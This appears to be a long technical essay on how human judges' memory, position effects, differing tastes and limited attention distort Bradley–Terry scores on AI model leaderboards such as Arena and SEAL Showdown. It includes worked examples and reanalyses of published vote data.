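Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared language models with 110 people who each chose 100 times between two buttons. After every choice, they saw what both buttons had paid. A short-memory rule, "take whichever button paid more last time", matched 67% of the people's choices. A rule that used the average of all earlier payoffs matched 65%. The two language models, both from 2024, followed the short-memory rule much more closely than the people did, matching it 78% to 91% of the time.

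People's choices right after a rare event are harder to reconcile with the short-memory model. In one task the safe button always paid 0, while the risky button paid +10 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. People who had just pressed the risky button and lost 1 pressed it again 52% of the time. After winning 10, they pressed it again only 33% of the time. In Perepelitsa's formula, a better payoff always makes a person more likely to repeat the choice, whatever the value of β. With β at 1, the chance of pressing the risky button again would be 29% after the loss and practically 100% after the win. The participants had to learn the payoffs as they went, whereas Perepelitsa's chooser knows the averages from the start, but it is hard to see how that difference would make people less likely to press the risky button again after a big win.

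Horowitz and Plonsky call this pattern "surprise triggers change". In a mirror-image task, where the risky button usually paid +1 but sometimes −10, people did switch away from it more often after the loss. Still, 67% of those who had just lost 10 pressed it again, compared with 78% after a gain.

A one-step memory also can't explain why a rare event influences choices for so long, or why that influence falls and then rises. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) named this pattern the wavy recency effect. With feedback on both options, people act as if a rare event matters least about three rounds after it happened. Its influence then grows, peaking 11 to 16 rounds after the event, according to *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023). *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) reports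 that the rate of risky choices after a rare gain is high on the next round, drops to a low point on the round after that, and then rises for about 15 rounds. In the short-memory model, the influence of any single outcome shrinks with every further choice, so it can't grow again a dozen rounds later.

Erev and Marx attribute the wave to people's search for patterns. People try to recall what happened after similar runs of outcomes and pick what worked then. Suppose a risky option loses 10 one time in ten, and someone is about to make their 64th choice. If the last three outcomes were all gains, they have about 44 similar moments to draw on. If one of the three was a loss, they have fewer than five, and a sample that small will often contain no further loss, so they may take the risk again soon after a loss.

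Recent outcomes also sway people's choices when those outcomes hold no information about the next one. In *Quantifying the immediate computational effects of preceding outcomes on subsequent risky choices*, Brooks and Sokol-Hessner (2020) analysed a large set of such gambles and found that people took fewer risks after larger recent payoffs. This supports a general worry about recent experience, but it contradicts the specific rule that good outcomes simply make people repeat their choices.

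### What a blind voter can credit

Perepelitsa's model requires a person who chooses an option, gets something from it and recognises the same option next time. People who pick an AI assistant by name meet all three conditions. They might start with a favourite based on reputation, ask it a question and switch to a competitor after a bad answer. If the model were right about them, a steady assistant could get more use than an erratic one that is just as good on average. Assistants with different averages could even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

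Arena's blind voting leaves little chance for a visitor's memory of a model's answer to affect a later vote on that model. Visitors see the models' names after each vote, but the next battle hides them again. If the site drew evenly from the 129 models in its log up to August 2024, the model a visitor had just voted for would appear in the next battle only 1.6% of the time. Even then, the visitor would have to recognise it by its style to give it credit for the earlier answer.

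The timing also differs, because the short-memory chooser picks an option before learning what reward it will give this time, while an Arena visitor reads both answers before voting. The visitor can therefore base the vote on what is on the screen, so memory matters less unless the answers are close or the visitor doesn't read them carefully.

A visitor can still remember that the left-hand answer was good, that answers in general were good, or that "Model A" was good earlier in the conversation. Each of these memories leads to a prediction, but Perepelitsa does not discuss votes on AI answers, so all three are inferences drawn partly from the short-memory model and partly from the experiments on people.

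### Repeating the side that paid off

If judges credit a good answer to the side where it appeared, a judge who voted left and was pleased with the answer should be slightly more likely to vote left again than one who voted left and was disappointed.

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same effect in a laboratory experiment. In it, 504 people chose between two coloured shapes, one on the left and one on the right, to win coins. Only the colour affected the chance of winning. The researchers told participants that the side was irrelevant and had them pass a quiz on the rules before starting. In one version, they explained the positions with a story about wind blowing coloured leaves to either side at random. The clearest test came from rounds that offered two colours absent from the round before, because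 nothing learned about colour in that previous round could help. In these rounds, people chose the same side again 47% to 48% of the time after a win and 43% to 44% after no win.

The habit of choosing the same side again after a win did not fade with practice. When 158 new participants played 200 rounds a day for three days, the effect was, if anything, stronger on the third day. It also lasted more than one round. In the first experiment, the effect in log-odds was 0.15 for the previous round and 0.08 for the one before it. The effect of the round before that was too small to be sure of.

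All of these repeat rates are below 50%, so people tended to switch sides whether they had won or not. On Arena, a simple count of how often voters repeat a side could therefore suggest that they don't favor a side after it gives them a good answer, even if they do. Detecting this tendency would require comparing repeat rates after satisfying and unsatisfying votes. Arena doesn't ask voters how satisfied they are, but the score of the model they chose could serve as a rough substitute.

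Under the short-memory model, this habit could produce streaks on one side or the other, but no lasting preference for either. Arena assigns AI models to slots at random, so both slots offer the same mix of good and bad answers, and a judge is equally likely to leave either one. Each slot's long-run share is therefore exactly one half. The habit also couldn't produce cycles between slots, because those require options with different average payoffs.

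### Harsher or milder after strong answers

If judges' memory of recent answers affects how they judge answers in general, contrast should make "both are bad" votes more common after strong answers and rarer after weak ones. Assimilation should do the opposite. This prediction is based mainly on the experiments with faces and only slightly on Perepelitsa's model, which keeps the zero point fixed.

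Those experiments suggest that both influences could operate at once. Good answers might raise the standard a visitor applies to the next pair, while the visitor's last verdict pulls the next verdict towards it. A "both are bad" vote would then make another one more likely, even though weak answers should make the next pair look better. An analysis that didn't separate the two influences could find no effect, as Kramer and Jones did when they left out the last rating.

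The effect is probably small. If the 0.14 that Kramer and Pustelnik measured applied to AI answers on the same ten-point scale, answers three points better than usual would make the next pair look 0.42 points worse. That would add a "both are bad" vote only if the better answer in that pair had been less than 0.42 points above the visitor's threshold. The choice between the two answers would stay the same, since both would look worse by the same amount.

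Arena's procedure might weaken the contrast effect further. Learning the models' names is a little like the feedback that removed the effect in Huang and colleagues' experiment, though a name gives less information about an answer than a score does. Many visitors also switch between very different tasks, and a poem may not be a useful standard for judging code. The effect should be easiest to find among people who make similar requests several times in a row.

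### The last turn of a conversation

Arena comes closest to the short-memory model when a visitor keeps chatting with both models before voting. "Model A" is then the same model in every turn, so the visitor can reasonably give it credit for an earlier answer. If the short-memory model is right, the latest turn will count for too much, and the vote will lean towards whichever model did well in it.

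Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B in 60% of turns, independently of earlier turns, and a visitor votes after three turns. A visitor who votes for the model that won the most turns will choose A 64.8% of the time. One who remembers only the last turn will choose A 60% of the time, which shrinks A's lead from 106 Elo points to 70.

The label can also mislead after a vote, when two new models take over the old labels in the same chat. Any goodwill towards "Model A" then carries over to a different model. Visitors can be swayed even if they know the models have changed, just as Ben-Artzi and colleagues' participants were swayed by the side even though they knew it didn't matter. However, if Model A's answer is always on the left, we can't tell from the votes alone whether people favour the label or the position.

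If visitors remember only the last turn when they vote, this could reverse the preference between two models, not just shrink the gap. Some models may start well and lose track as a conversation gets longer. If A clearly wins the first two turns but usually does worse than B in the third, visitors who weigh all three turns will tend to favour A, while those who remember only the last will favour B. Swapping the two models' positions would not help A, because its weak turn would still come last.

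## The view that random placement and many votes cancel order effects

A voter who always picks the left-hand answer is no help in judging any single pair, but gives no model an advantage if each appears on the left equally often. Zheng and colleagues' remedy of random positions relies on this. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which collects programmers' choices between two code completions inside their editor, shuffles their order for the same reason. The argument is sound if placement is random and every model gains equally from the better position, but it can fail if either condition is missing or if a model's matches follow a pattern.

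### Balanced placement keeps the order and shrinks the gap

Let d be the true gap between models A and B in log-odds, and let b be the slot effect, which is what the better slot adds to an answer's log-odds of winning. A then wins with probability σ(d + b) in the better slot and σ(d − b) in the worse one, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. If A spends half its battles with B in each slot, its observed win rate is

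P(A beats B) = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

When the models are equally good, d is zero and the two terms add up to one, so A wins half the time. Both terms rise with d, so A wins more than half the time only if it is the better model. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this and also shows that a slot effect always pulls the observed win rate towards 50%. The logistic curve flattens away from its middle, so the better model gains less in the good slot than it loses in the bad one.

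Suppose that equally good answers split 60 to 40 in favour of one slot (an invented figure). Then b is ln(60/40), or 0.405, and a model that always had the better slot would gain 70 Elo points. With balanced placement and a true gap of 0.50 in log-odds, A wins 71.2% of the time in the better slot and 52.4% in the worse one. The average is 61.8%, compared with 62.2% without a slot effect, so the estimated gap is 0.48 instead of 0.50.

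| True lead in Elo points | Observed lead, 60–40 slot effect | Observed lead, 70–30 slot effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| 87 (a gap of 0.50) | 83 | 73 |
| 174 | 167 | 148 |
| 347 | 337 | 305 |

For small gaps, the observed lead is the true lead multiplied by 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). This factor is 0.96 for a 60–40 slot effect and 0.84 for a 70–30 one.

Because the shrinkage isn't quite proportional, the averaged votes no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as Cai and colleagues also prove. Suppose A leads B by 174 points and B leads C by 174. With a 60–40 slot effect, the votes give leads of about 167 points each, or 335 in total, but a direct comparison of A and C gives 337. Two equally good models could therefore end up two points apart, a very small error for a leaderboard, if one had faced only B and the other only C.

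The amount of shrinkage also depends on why voters favour a slot. The formula assumes that every voter leans slightly towards it. If instead 20% of voters take the first answer without reading the other, and the rest have no leaning, equal answers still split 60 to 40. But the 87-point lead then shrinks to 69 points instead of 83. The two models are ranked correctly in both cases, so the difference matters mainly to people who use the scores to predict win rates.

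### What a large number of votes adds

Random placement balances the slots only on average, so any one model will appear slightly more or less often in the better slot than in the worse one. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which uses language models to judge pairs of texts, shows that, to a first approximation, ignoring the slot effect shifts an item's score by the slot effect times the item's imbalance, which is its share of comparisons in the better slot minus its share in the worse one. The typical imbalance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons.

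At 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on Arena's leaderboard, the imbalance is typically about three percentage points. A 60–40 slot effect would then move the score by about two Elo points. It would move the score by less than one point at 10,000 votes.

In a practical check from the same paper, judges compared texts on many features, and the slot effect differed significantly between features. But with about 40 comparisons per item, giving each feature its own slot effect instead of a shared one moved the median score by only 1% of the spread between items. Scores shifted most for the features with the largest slot effects, as the approximation predicts.

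A leaderboard's confidence intervals already account for the random noise that these shifts add. If the site tosses a coin to decide which model goes on the left, someone who always votes left is choosing a model at random. For a model with 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents of known strength, the standard error is about 11 points, and slot imbalance accounts for only 4% of the variance.

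More votes reduce this noise but can't correct a lasting imbalance. If the better slot wins 60% of battles between equally good models, a model that gets that slot in 55% of its battles gains about 7 points, however many votes it receives.

### Showing each pair in both orders

Researchers who use model judges often have them judge every pair twice, once in each order. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) did this in *LLM Comparative Assessment* with summaries, dialogue responses and other generated texts. Comparing N texts fully this way takes N(N − 1) judgments, but it also lets researchers test for position effects. Each text appears equally often in both positions, so each position should win half the time, however much the texts differ in quality. If one position wins more, Liusie and colleagues reweight the judge's probabilities until both win equally often. Fathullah and Gales (2025),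 in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, describe a simpler version that averages the judge's two probabilities for each pair.

Swapping works less well with people, because a person may remember the first verdict and repeat it, which carries the slot effect from the first viewing into the second. A site could ask a different person instead, but that person would be judging answers to someone else's question, whereas Arena's visitors vote on their own prompts. The site would also learn less about the models from a second vote on the same two answers than from a vote on a new prompt.

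Perfect balance also helps only a little. With a 60–40 slot effect, it reduces the variance by 4% compared with random placement, roughly what a site would gain by collecting 4% more votes. Showing every pair twice requires twice as many votes. A site that wants perfect balance could instead put A on the left in exactly half of its battles with B, using a new prompt each time.

### Fitting a home-advantage term

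The other remedy leaves the votes alone and changes the formula:

log-odds that the left-hand model wins = left-hand model's score − right-hand model's score + b

Sports statisticians use the same term to model home advantage. Fang and colleagues describe it as a special case of Bradley–Terry models that include information about the circumstances of each comparison. Maximum likelihood estimation fits b and the scores together.

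This also undoes the shrinkage. In the example above, A's log-odds were 0.905 in the better slot and 0.095 in the worse one. Their average is 0.50, the true gap, while averaging the percentages gave 0.48.

With human judges, the site needs no extra votes to estimate the term. It only has to record which model was on which side. Every decisive vote helps to estimate b, so 100,000 votes between evenly matched models would give its value to within about one Elo point. But using the term means assuming that the slot effect is the same for all voters, prompts and models. If the effect actually comes from the 20% of voters who never read the second answer, the term raises the observed lead only from 69 points to 72, still well short of 87.

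Ties complicate the formula. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which uses human votes to study where to place advertisements in chatbot answers, combines a home-advantage term with a tie option, following Davidson and Beaver (1977). In such models, ties are most common when the answer in the worse slot is better by exactly b, because the slot effect then makes the two answers look equal. With a 60–40 slot effect, that difference would be 70 points. Arena could test for this by checking whether ties are most common between models with equal ratings or between models whose ratings differ.

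### Placement that is not random

A home-advantage term can correct for many kinds of uneven placement. Cai and colleagues simulated judges who saw a particular item in each pair first 75% of the time. Fits that ignored the order got worse, while fits that included it recovered the slot effect more accurately as judgments accumulated. Real judgments by language models gave similar results, even when the researchers swapped the usual order in only 5% of cases.

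The correction fails under some schedules, however. Suppose a site only matched new models with old ones and always put the new one on the left. A left-hand advantage of 70 points would then produce the same votes as new models that were all 70 points better, so no statistical method could distinguish the two using only the votes. Showing even one pair in both orders would make it possible in principle to separate them, though estimating the left-hand advantage accurately would take many such votes.

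Randomly assigned placement can still end up uneven among the recorded votes if people are free not to vote. Suppose half the visitors leave without voting whenever the weaker model is on the left, perhaps because its answer puts them off. The stronger model is then on the left in two thirds of the remaining votes. If the left slot has a 60–40 advantage, the stronger model's 87-point lead would be measured as 107 points. Arena's converted chats, where visitors can skip the vote, might be vulnerable to this problem.

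Researchers can unbalance the votes when they clean the data. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only those Copilot Arena votes in which the user accepted the second completion, because users may accept the first without really looking at the other. The paper doesn't use these votes to rank models, but if it did, the filter's effect would depend on why users favor the first completion. If some users accept the first completion without looking at the second and the rest have no leaning, a ranking based only on second-completion votes would recover the 87-point lead exactly. If every user leans slightly towards the first, the same filter would increase the lead to 104 points.

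### A slot effect that differs between models

Balanced placement cancels order effects because A's gain in the better slot equals B's gain when they swap places. Long answers could make those gains unequal. A rater who has read a long, satisfactory answer on the left may not bother to read the one on the right, but after a short answer they probably have the patience for both. A model that writes long answers would then gain more from the left slot than a concise one.

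Suppose a long-winded model gains 0.6 in log-odds when it is on the left and a concise model gains only 0.2, though their answers are equally good. With balanced placement, the long-winded model wins 54.8% of the votes, a lead of 33 Elo points. Showing each pair in both orders gives the same result. Adding a home-advantage term increases the lead slightly, to 35 points, because the average gain of 0.4 is counted as the slot effect and the remaining 0.2 as a difference in quality.

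A leaderboard's operators could instead estimate two scores for each model, one for each side it appears on. They would then have to decide which score, or what mixture of the two, represents the model's quality, and the votes can't determine that.

Randomising left and right does not randomise which answer people read first when one model is faster than the other. If voters start with whichever answer finishes first, they will read the fast model's answer first whichever side it is on. If being read first carries a 60–40 advantage, the fast model could gain up to 70 rating points, and this gain would not show up in a term for left and right. Sites can prevent this by showing both answers only when both are ready, but voters then have to wait for the slower model. In Copilot Arena, people became less likely to accept either completion as that wait increased.

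### Matches that follow a pattern

The cancellation argument also applies to carry-over if the site draws each new pair at random. Suppose the previous battle inclines a visitor towards one of the next two answers, adding c to that answer's log-odds of winning. If the answer is equally likely to come from A or B, the formula is the same as before, with c in place of b. Carry-over then shrinks the gap between the models but keeps their order. Arena's standard battles come close to meeting the random-draw condition because they draw a new pair each time.

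The argument is weaker when earlier results influence later matches. Fang and colleagues note that standard analyses implicitly assume that the choice of what to compare is independent of the competitors' strength, and that real data may violate this assumption. In a winner-stays-on format, for example, stronger models would more often face voters who had just chosen them. If voters tend to stick with their last choice, stronger models would benefit from this more often than weaker ones.

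### SEAL Showdown: one answer from the model already in use

A leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI uses this kind of format. Its votes come from Playground, a chat app that gives Scale's contributors free access to leading models (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). The app occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer a comparison. One answer comes from the model the user was already talking to, which Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) calls the "in-flow" model, and the other comes from an opponent chosen by the app. The app hides both models' names and streams the answers side by side, and the user chooses left, right, "both good" or "both bad".

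Users can decline a comparison only before they see any answers, so a bad answer can't prompt them to skip it. After the vote, the app reveals the models' names and continues the conversation with the winning answer, or with the in-flow model's answer after a tie. It also nudges the user to switch to the winning model. A model that wins one comparison is therefore more likely to be the in-flow model in the next.

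Scale AI does not say how the app decides which answer goes on the left. To correct for possible effects, it adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, a constant and an indicator of which model was in-flow. In the report's chart of wins by answer length, the first model of each pair is the left-hand one, so the constant captures any advantage of being on the left. If the in-flow model were always on the same side, the two terms would measure the same thing and the fit couldn't separate them. The app therefore presumably varies the sides, though not necessarily at random.

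The in-flow term matters because some models are in-flow much more often than others. At the time of the report, Playground's users heavily favoured GPT-4.1. The app prioritises pairs that need more votes, which spreads battles across models more evenly than usage, but it can only match a pair when someone is already talking to one of the two models. If a model were in-flow in 70% of its battles, and being in-flow gave the same advantage as a 60–40 slot effect, the model would gain about 28 Elo points without a correction. That is more than the 19 points that separated GPT-5 Chat in first place from Claude Opus 4.1 in second in September 2025.

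The report doesn't estimate either term, so we can't tell how much the correction changes the ranking. Arena's converted chats show a same-company advantage, which is some reason to expect an advantage for the in-flow model.

A single in-flow term could also remove real preferences from the scores. People can choose their model in Playground, so many will be talking to one that suits them. Suppose 80% of users prefer model P to model Q by 0.4 in log-odds, the other 20% prefer Q by the same amount, and everyone talks to the model they prefer. If each user votes once and familiarity has no effect, P wins 55.9% of the votes, a lead of 41 Elo points. A fit with an in-flow term would attribute this whole lead to P being in-flow more often and give the two models equal scores. This is because the term captures any preference for the model a user is already talking to, whether it comes from familiarity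 or was the reason they chose that model.

Scale AI also adjusts for differences in answer length, formatting and loading time. The length adjustment corrects for a strong general preference for long answers. The left-hand model won 67% of the time when its answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. But the adjustment assumes that length has the same effect on both sides, so it wouldn't correct for long answers gaining more than short ones from being on the left.

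After GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on the leaderboard, Scale AI ran a separate test to check whether the voting format was responsible. Annotators wrote prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models, instead of voting in the middle of their own conversations. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5, the model still lost most of its battles with 11 of the 12, winning only 26% against Claude Opus 4.1, for example. The in-flow format alone is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's low rank. However, the test had only 55 to 84 battles per opponent, all involving GPT-5, so it is much too small to show whether the format changes the order of models that are close together.

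## The view that single scores fail for reasons other than memory

Even if balanced placement cancels order effects, one score per model can still fit the votes poorly. Votes can depart from the Bradley–Terry formula because judges have different tastes, some models are near-copies of each other, or judges overlook details that matter. None of these causes requires judges to remember an earlier battle, so a poor fit to Arena's votes isn't in itself evidence of short memory.

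### Consistent judges, cyclic majority

The best-known example comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Suppose three judges rank three models from best to worst:

- Judge 1: A, B, C
- Judge 2: B, C, A
- Judge 3: C, A, B

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are cyclic, although every judge has a consistent ranking.

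A single judge's votes can also form a cycle when the prompts vary. Suppose the three rankings are one person's rankings of the models on code, poems and translations. If that person asks for each equally often, A will beat B in two thirds of their votes, B will beat C in two thirds, and C will beat A in two thirds. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports similar cycles among AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It treats measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three measures gave a majority cycle among three models. The search covered every set of three, which made cycles easy to find, so we can't tell from this result how often three given models would form one.

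Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, leaving aside exact ties, scores can place every pair's majority winner above its loser if and only if there is no majority cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. In their simulation, about 6% of mixes of the six possible rankings of three options produced a cycle.

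They also proved that when three or more judges rank a large number of options, a cycle is almost certain. These cycles arise by chance because the panel is small, so Arena's crowd need not produce any. In their main model, the chance that a random judge ranks one option above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula. With enough judges, the majorities would therefore follow the options' strengths, and no cycle would remain unless some strengths were equal.

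### Wrong odds without a cycle

Disagreement can also produce win rates that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, even without a cycle. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) describe a population in which 60% of people rank six models in the order a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The votes on every pair then split 60 to 40. If all pairs get the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores imply that a beats b only about 53% of the time and beats f about 66% of the time. The scores put the models in the majority's order, but most of the predicted win rates are wrong.

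In the paper's first population, 40% of people like f best and like a, b and c least. In its second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, yet both populations would cast exactly the same votes on every pair. No analysis of pooled votes can tell them apart, so Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking method that asks each user for several comparisons.

Suppose again that A is the favourite against B, and B against C. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the favourite wins in the more lopsided of the other two pairs. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) also defines two weaker conditions.

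- Moderate transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the favourite wins in the closer of those two pairs.
- Weak transitivity: A beats C at least half the time.

The Bradley–Terry model requires exact odds on top of strong transitivity. Only votes that violate weak transitivity form a true cycle.

Snack choices analysed by Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, fall between these levels. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. Difficulty comparing chocolate with fruit could explain these figures, but so could a split in tastes, where a little over half the people always prefer chocolate, the rest always prefer fruit, and most people overall like KitKat more than M&M's.

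Si also gives two cases that only one of these explanations fits. In the first, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Differing tastes alone can't produce this, because at least 80% of people would have to prefer both A to B and B to C, and anyone with a consistent ranking who does so also prefers A to C. Some difficulty in comparing A with C must be involved. The second case is Condorcet's circle, which requires judges with differing tastes, because difficulty can push a choice towards 50–50 but can't reverse it. In the two experiments Si reanalysed, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, differing tastes alone explained the departures from strong transitivity well.

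Cycles can also be wider under the short-memory model than under differing tastes alone. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three wins in a cycle, so in any mixture of such rankings the three win rates add up to at most 200%. A cycle in which each model beat the next 80% of the time would therefore rule out differing tastes as the only cause. The short-memory model has no such limit, and the win rates in its widest example above add up to 281%. A narrow cycle like X, Y, Z could come from either cause.

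### Near-copies

Suppose a listener chooses between two recordings of the same symphony, one slightly better played. Only the playing differs, so the better recording wins nearly every time. Against a jazz record, either recording might win about half the time, because that choice is a matter of taste. Scores far enough apart to explain the first result also imply that one recording should do much better than the other against jazz. The economist Gérard Debreu used an example of this kind against Luce's axiom in 1960.

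Bakshi and colleagues expected the same pattern among AI models, since companies release many versions and sizes of the same model. They add a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (i's score − j's score)

Unrelated models have a k of 1. A higher k means that votes on the pair are more decisive than the scores imply. At a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

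The multiplier has a simple explanation in Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of judgment. How good an AI model seems varies from vote to vote around its score. Two near-copies tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so much of this variation cancels when a judge compares them. If their variations have correlation ρ, the difference between them varies only √(1 − ρ) times as much as for two uncorrelated models, so the same gap in scores counts for 1/√(1 − ρ) times as much. A correlation of 0.47 gives a multiplier of 1.37.

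This effect can't create a cycle, because a positive multiplier never changes which model is the favourite. Suppose A and B are near-copies with a k of 1.37, A's score is 0.5 above B's, and B's is 0.1 above that of an unrelated model, C. Then A beats B 66.5% of the time, B beats C 52.5% and A beats C 64.6%. This violates strong transitivity but not moderate transitivity. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a wider family of models that divide the score gap between two options by a measure of the distance between them, and these all satisfy moderate transitivity too.

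The short-memory model makes no special prediction for near-copies. In Perepelitsa's formula, the chance of leaving one option for another depends on the first option's payoffs and the second's average payoff, not on whether the two tend to do well on the same occasions. A near-copy and an unrelated model with the same payoffs would therefore fare equally well against a given rival. The near-copy effect should also appear in a visitor's first vote, when there is no earlier battle to remember.

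### Limited attention

Judges may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious mistake that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both cases with one formula:

log-odds = default + attention × difference in quality

The difference in quality is the one a judge would see after careful thought. Attention multiplies that difference by zero or more, and the default is any leaning unrelated to quality. If attention is low, a large difference in quality can look like a tie. The votes alone can't distinguish low attention from a small difference in quality, since halving the attention and doubling the difference gives the same odds.

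Uneven attention can put the wrong model first even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Judges easily see what is wrong with C when they compare it with B, but they miss much of what makes A better than either. They might choose A over B 59.9% of the time, A over C 59.9% and B over C 88.1%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, B has more wins in total than A, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 21 Elo points ahead, even though the majority preferences contain no cycle.

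Without defaults, limited attention can't produce a cycle, because it shrinks or stretches differences without reversing them. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, limited attention should bring votes between them closer to 50–50, whereas the near-copy effect should make those votes more decisive.

Under the attention model, a vote depends on how carefully the judge examines the current pair, and the outcome of the previous battle matters only if it affects that care. Response times could help reveal differences in care. Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer it was. People also differed greatly in how sharply they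 could tell the bars apart, with the steepness of their response curves varying sixfold.

### A small misfit in Arena's votes

To test the single-score assumption, Xing measured how much of the pattern in Arena's votes the best-fitting scores leave unexplained. In the example with the overlooked model A, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. Around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A, they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, whereas under the Bradley–Terry formula they would sum to zero. A least-squares fit of scores leaves a third of this sum, 0.67, unexplained on each side of the triangle. Xing calls this leftover the cyclic component, and in this example it makes up 31% of the total squared log-odds.

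The name is misleading, because A beats both of its rivals in this example. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) likewise calls any three items "cyclical" if their differences don't cancel in this way. Neither measure alone can show that preferences run in a circle. Such tests also require comparisons that form closed loops. If a site compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, scores would fit any set of votes perfectly.

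Xing started from a public release of 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models, dropped the ties and kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic component was 4.2% of the total. Some of it must be noise, so Xing simulated votes 2,000 times from the best Bradley–Terry fit. The cyclic component averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was as large as the real one in only 0.8% of them. A standard likelihood test gave nearly the same result, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these votes exactly.

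The misfit was very small, however. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise, while the result of a fair coin toss contains one bit. By Xing's approximation, the loss in natural-log units is one eighth of the average squared error in log-odds. A loss of 0.0013 bits would correspond to a typical error of about 15 Elo points per pair, or two percentage points in the win rate of evenly matched models.

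No single triangle of models stood out after Xing corrected for the number of triangles. The result held with minimums of 50 and 200 votes per pair, but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win, as in Arena's own method.

Xing cautions that the votes come from many people and many prompts, so differences in taste or in the kinds of prompt could produce the same misfit as limited attention. The test also covers only the pairs that Arena chose to show. It included no information about what each voter had seen before, so it provides no evidence for or against short memory.

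### Related models in 1.8 million votes

The triangles with the largest deviations in Xing's data involved closely related versions of models such as GPT-4. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether such relationships matter, using about 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Before looking at the votes, they classified every pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes. The multipliers below are relative to unrelated pairs, with 95% intervals for the main result.

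| Relationship | Pairs in the 2024 log | Multiplier, 2024 log | Same, ties as half wins | Multiplier, 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.06 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. These percentages correspond to Elo leads of 105 and 73 points. Comparing direct and indirect results across all pairs, without relying on the fitted multipliers, gave similar figures for related models and almost exactly the Bradley–Terry prediction for unrelated ones.

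The 2025 release contained 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers together differed from Bradley–Terry (p = 0.004), but there were too few votes to establish each one separately. The results from the two years are compatible, so this is a modest replication.

Arena often tests a new model heavily just after launch, so timing might have explained the multipliers for related models. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, those multipliers hardly changed (1.36, 1.23 and 1.13). Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching close together had no such effect. The multipliers for related models also stayed above 1 for English prompts, code and other prompts, and after an adjustment for the mix of prompts each pair received. In the 2025 data, giving each model a separate score for each of 20 topics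 made the multipliers larger.

The treatment of ties matters more. Related models tie more often, but when judges do pick a winner, their choices are more one-sided. A statistical model with a separate probability for ties reduced the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21 and left the other two multipliers nearly unchanged.

Similar wording seems to be part of the explanation. In the 2025 release, votes were more decisive when the two answers used more similar words, and after accounting for this, how the models were related added little. In 2024, the relationship still mattered after accounting for wording or style. In both years, similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. This fits the idea that judges compare near-copies on the few details that differ, and it contradicts the simplest version of the attention account, in which near-copies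 should look closer than they are.

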